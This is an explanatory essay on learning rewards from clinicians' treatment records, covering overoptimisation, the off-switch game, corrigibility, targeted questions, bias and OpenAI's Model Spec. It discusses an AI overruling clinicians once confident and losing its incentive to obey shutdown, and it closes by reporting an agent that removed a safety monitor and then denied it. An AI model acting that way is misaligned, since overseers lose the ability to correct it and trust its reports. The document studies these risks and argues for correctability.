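An optimiser picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may be high because the action is good or because the analyst has overestimated it. Suppose the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses used in sepsis studies are all equally good for some patient, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by about 2.0 on average. With only two combinations, the average overestimate is 0.56.

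Errors also tend to be largest for treatments that clinicians rarely use. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good, but the estimate for a rarely used one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 24 estimates each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The rarely used treatment will rank first about 42% of the time.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learned reward can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy with high regret. For example, suppose clinicians give a very large dose in one decision out of 1,000. The true reward for that dose is 5 lower than for the alternatives, but the learned reward is 5 higher and is correct for everything else. This error of 10 averages only 0.01 over the recorded decisions. A program that maximises the learned reward will give everyone the very large dose and lose 5 per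 patient. If the error were at most 0.01 for every action, the program could lose no more than 0.02 per patient.

If the records cover every action in every state, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the rarest decisions determine how low that error has to be. To keep the error on the very large dose below 0.1, the analyst would need an average error below 0.0001.

A common safeguard is to penalise the program for departing from current practice. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is

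π_new(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) exp( r̂(s,a)/β )

where π_b is the behaviour policy and r̂ is the learned reward. In the example, the very large dose goes to 1.2% of patients if β is 2, 13% if it is 1 and 96% if it is 0.5. All three figures are well above the clinicians' 0.1%. Fluri and colleagues prove that high regret can persist with penalties of this kind, and a stronger penalty also leaves less room to improve on current practice.

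Experiments with language models have produced the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, the scores the large model gave them rose at first and then fell.

An analyst also can't judge the danger from how close two rewards are numerically. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as happens with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on normal pressure. Weights of 1 and 100 give the same ranking even though they are far apart. The agenda lists questions about what happens when a program maximises a slightly wrong reward, including whether results get worse gradually or suddenly,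 and whether there are safer ways to use such a reward.

### Deferring to people

One proposal is to design the program to treat its goal as uncertain and people as a source of information about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, which often means acting differently than they would if they were only trying to do the task well. For example, a clinician who always gives the current drug teaches the robot little about how they weigh side effects. The clinician could teach it more by demonstrating what to do with the weaker drug, where the decision is closer.

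The same group applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* in 2017. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person block it. Let u be the action's value to the person compared with doing nothing. Acting at once is worth the average of u, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows u and blocks the action only when u is negative, deferring is worth

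E[ max(u, 0) ] ≥ max( E[u], 0 )

So deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of u. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to the two rewards for the weaker drug. On average, giving the drug is then worth −0.03, waiting is worth 0, and letting a perfectly reliable clinician decide is worth 0.17.

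The benefit shrinks if the clinician is unreliable. Clinicians who choose as noisily as the softmax model implies would approve the drug 59% of the time when they should and 40% of the time when they shouldn't, so deferring to them is worth only 0.02. The benefit also shrinks as the program becomes more certain about the reward. If the program assigns 95% probability to the outcome-only reward, acting is worth 0.31 and deferring to a clinician who judges correctly 90% of the time is worth 0.29, so a program that maximises expected reward will overrule the clinician.

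All of this treats the clinicians' variation as error. Economists read softmax differently, with each clinician also responding to something about the patient that the record omits. If the outcome-only reward is right, giving everyone the weaker drug is worth 0.35 per patient. Letting clinicians decide is worth 0.20 if their variation is noise, but log(1 + e^0.35), or 0.88, if the economists' reading is correct. The same records are therefore consistent with automation gaining 0.14 per patient or losing 0.53, even when the program has the right reward.

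In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, also from 2017, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot that infers the person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But in their simulations, a robot whose model left out features the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. They suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience, and that a robot inclined to disobey its first orders probably has a wrong model, because it doesn't yet have enough evidence to justify overruling the person.

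Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) extends the objection with examples in which a programmer's error removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The same can happen in the running example if the analyst rules out any drug cost and fixes the weight at 3.47 because that fits thousands of old decisions. The program will then predict that clinicians withhold the weaker drug by mistake in 41% of cases. When a clinician stops an injection because of its side effects, the program will treat this as one of those mistakes and learn nothing from it.

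Armstrong and Mindermann's bound on regret showed that caution can't make up for knowing nothing about how people decide. Carey's examples show that a program uncertain about the reward may still not defer to people if the true reward isn't among the possibilities it considers. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works. In a hospital, that component could be a stop button on the infusion pump that cuts off the drug regardless of what the program has inferred.

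### Asking targeted questions

A program can also ask people about whatever the records leave unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter, or perhaps the person was concentrating on the cup. They model the probability of a path as

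P(path) ∝ exp( Σ β_i θ_i φ_i ), summed over features i

Here φ_i is the total of feature i along the path, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention the person paid to it. A feature has no effect on behaviour if either θ_i or β_i is zero, so we can't tell from the demonstrations alone which one is zero.

The method, published in May, looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. The threshold for wide variation depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate paths that do and don't take each feature into account, then compare the observed variation with both. A language model helps exclude features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. When fitting the reward, the researchers give each set of demonstrations more influence over the features the person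 was attending to. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the method recovered people's rewards better than asking at random or collecting demonstrations without guidance.

In October, the same researchers pointed out in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) that repeating a demonstration is hard for someone who struggled the first time. Their robot instead shows the person two possible paths and asks which is better. The method keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-taught features, discards the estimates for neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The robot then asks the question whose answer should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most, and tells the person which feature to focus on. In simulations that began with ten demonstrations, starting from the revised estimates improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard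 method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the revised estimates and the explanations each helped, and they worked better together.

The choice of question would matter as much in a hospital. Suppose an analyst wants to be about 95% sure which of the two rewards is right, and clinicians answer hypothetical questions as noisily as they make decisions. Questions about the current drug can't distinguish the rewards, because both predict 80%. The analyst would need roughly 300 answers to questions about the drug that works with probability 0.9, but only about 40 to questions about the weaker drug, or about 11 if having time to think makes clinicians half as noisy.

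Telling clinicians what to focus on could hide how they weigh one feature against another, however. *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that people who get an explanation judge only by the features it names. If clinicians compare treatments only by their side effects, their answers show that side effects are bad but not how much recovery would make up for them. The analyst would have to infer the size of the penalty from how consistently the clinicians answer, and that estimate would depend on the assumed temperature. A question that asks clinicians to weigh side effects against a ten-point gain in the chance of recovery measures the trade-off directly.

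These methods also need a list of features that includes whatever the model is missing. If doctors respond to how a patient looks and nobody has put that on the list, the program's questions can't cover it. Asking the clinician an open question, such as why they waited, might help.

### Matching the use to the risk

A hospital can use the same records in ways that carry very different risks.

| Use | What it requires | What limits the harm from a mistake |
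|---|---|---|
| Auditing practice | Accurate records and fair comparisons between patients | People interpret the results before changing anything |
| Flagging unusual decisions | Calibrated predictions of what clinicians do | A reviewer checks each case |
| Recommending treatment | The right goals and accurate treatment effects | The clinician can refuse |
| Acting without approval | The same, plus any relevant information missing from the chart | Only limits and stop controls set in advance |

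The study of the Belgian anaesthetists showed that an audit may not need a reward. The main danger is that managers will treat a difference between clinicians as a fault when it arises because some have sicker patients.

Flagging possible mistakes works better with a predicted policy than with a reward. For the weaker drug, the outcome-only reward would make every decision to wait look like a mistake, and the reward with a drug cost would make every decision to treat look like one. A policy model flags only decisions that most clinicians wouldn't have made. But most flags may still be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 decisions are real mistakes, and the model flags 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the sound decisions, reviewers will get 114 cases, of which 16 are mistakes. Reviewing those cases may be worth their time, but the flags would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

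A clinician can check a recommendation before acting on it, but this check is weaker than it looks. The critical care physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study moved towards the advice they were given, and their decisions did not improve. A hospital could reduce the risk by having the program recommend a treatment only when it is the better choice under every plausible reward in the feasible set. The current drug would pass this test, since giving it is better than waiting by 1.39 under every reward on the line. For the weaker drug, the program would instead show the expected benefit and side effects and leave the choice to the clinician.

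The same test is necessary but not sufficient for a program that acts on its own. Clinicians withhold the current drug from one patient in five, and some of those patients may have an allergy or another problem that the chart omits. The analyst fitted all the rewards to the same incomplete records, so checking whether they agree can't reveal such problems.

### Unequal care in the records

If clinicians have treated some patients less well than others, an inferred reward may represent the difference in treatment as one of their goals. Suppose clinicians give the drug to 80% of patients in group A and 60% of equally ill patients in group B, perhaps because group B's wards have fewer staff. As with the day and night patients earlier, the fitted weights on normal pressure are 3.47 for group A and 1.01 for group B.

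Acting on these weights can widen the gap between the groups. For example, a new treatment that raises the chance of normal pressure by 0.5 and has side effects that score −1 is worth 0.73 for group A and −0.49 for group B. The program would therefore give it to everyone in group A and nobody in group B, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

Leaving the group out of the model would produce one weight of about 2.12 if the groups are equal in size, and both groups would get the new treatment. But other variables, such as the ward, can still indicate a patient's group. The analyst could instead require recovery to count equally for everyone. With a weight of 3.47 for both groups, group B's lower treatment rate appears as an extra penalty of 0.98 for treating those patients. The hospital can investigate the reason for that penalty. The program should take the penalty into account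 if the drug's side effects really are worse for group B, but if the cause is short staffing, the hospital should remove the penalty from the reward before using the program.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined widely used software that selected US patients for extra support. The software predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software didn't use IRL, but a reward inferred from treatment decisions can go wrong for the same reason if those decisions depend on access to care as well as need.

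### When advice changes the data

Once clinicians start receiving advice, their decisions are no longer independent evidence of what they want. Suppose their true reward is the one with a drug cost of 1. If the weaker drug becomes available and nobody advises them, they will use it in 40% of cases. That rate, together with the old records, would identify the right weight and cost.

Now suppose the hospital introduces its outcome-only adviser at the same time, and in half of cases clinicians follow its advice to give the drug. They will then give the weaker drug 70% of the time. An analyst who overlooks the influence of the advice would solve 0.4w − c = 1.39 and 0.1w − c = 0.85, and get a weight of about 1.80 and a drug cost of −0.67. The negative cost implies that clinicians like giving the drug for its own sake. Updating the reward with these estimates would make the program more confident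 in its bad advice, and the hospital would miss the chance to use the change in treatment to find the original error.

The hospital could avoid this by withholding the advice from a random sample of cases and using only those to update the reward. With 100 such decisions, the standard error is about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 40% use that the true reward predicts from the 59% that the outcome-only reward predicts. The sample becomes less useful over time, though, if clinicians get used to the advice and follow it even when they don't see it. Keeping the records from before the program preserves some evidence of what they did without it.

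### When the AI diagnoses better than the expert

Physicians may no longer be the best diagnosticians available, which would make learning from their decisions less attractive. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how an earlier version worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program or physician being tested starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask another model for further findings.

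In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians tested in the earlier version had no access to textbooks or colleagues. According to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, access to textbooks and internet searches raised physicians' accuracy only from 22% to 36% in the newer study, so the objection is partly answered. The same article reports TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. The study was also a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex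 Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, it didn't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV.

Copying clinicians' decisions is of little use to a program that can outperform them. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives the example of chess, where a program that imitates strong players might end up slightly better than any of them but has to optimise something like a reward to invent new strategies.

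Even so, more accurate probabilities don't determine how high the probability of a disease should be before a radiologist diagnoses it. In Chan and colleagues' study, the average radiologist's preferences implied diagnosing pneumonia when its probability was above 13%, while the threshold for a radiologist at the 90th percentile was 11%. If an AI correctly calculated that a patient had a 12% chance of pneumonia, the radiologist at the 90th percentile would diagnose it, but the average one would not.

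So clinicians may remain a good source of goals even when they are no longer the best source of beliefs. Combining their goals with an AI's beliefs requires separating the clinicians' goals from their own beliefs in the records, which is difficult. If clinicians underestimate a drug's success rate, as in the earlier example, the analyst has to use their mistaken estimate to infer the weight, and the program should then use the true rate to choose treatments.

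A more capable program is also harder for people to correct. When the two rewards for the weaker drug are equally likely, deferring to a clinician is better than waiting only if the clinician judges the proposal correctly more than 54% of the time. Clinicians may not reach that accuracy if they can't follow the program's reasoning. A proposal would be easier to judge if it stated the expected chance of recovery and the side effects, because clinicians would only have to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

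### Instructions and inferred preferences

People can also say what they want. Suppose the clinicians tell the analyst that the drug's side effects are worth accepting only if it raises the chance of normal pressure by at least 20 percentage points. Then c = 0.2w, and combining this with the earlier equation, 0.4w − c = 1.39, gives w = 6.93 and c = 1.39. The clinicians' statement identifies a single reward on a line of possible rewards that no number of similar records could narrow down.

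The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives instructions a similar role. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. But OpenAI also expects models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises this as grasping what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

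The Spec limits how far a model may take such inferences. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes its warning that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. It also shouldn't adopt a one-sided perspective because it thinks the user wants to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

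In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order desserts on impulse now asks for a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), the model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding, rather than simply placing the order or flatly refusing. It should also keep track of which preferences the user stated and which it inferred. A hospital program could do the same for a doctor who had asked for a reminder to check kidney function before prescribing a certain drug, and who then orders it before the results are back.

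Instructions are also imperfect evidence of what people want. People write them with typical cases in mind, and what clinicians say about side effects may differ from what they do in practice. It also matters whose instructions count. Treatment records reflect clinicians' choices, but patients live with the side effects and may weigh them differently. OpenAI settles such questions for its models with a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean the company was judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

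In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain, so it may stop deferring once it becomes confident. The Spec instead requires models to cooperate with legitimate correction and shutdown even when they are confident, because their confidence may be mistaken. Users and developers cannot override this requirement. This answers part of Carey's objection, because the requirement doesn't depend on the model being right about what people want.

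It depends on training that makes models follow the rule, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz welcomes the new section on oversight but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.
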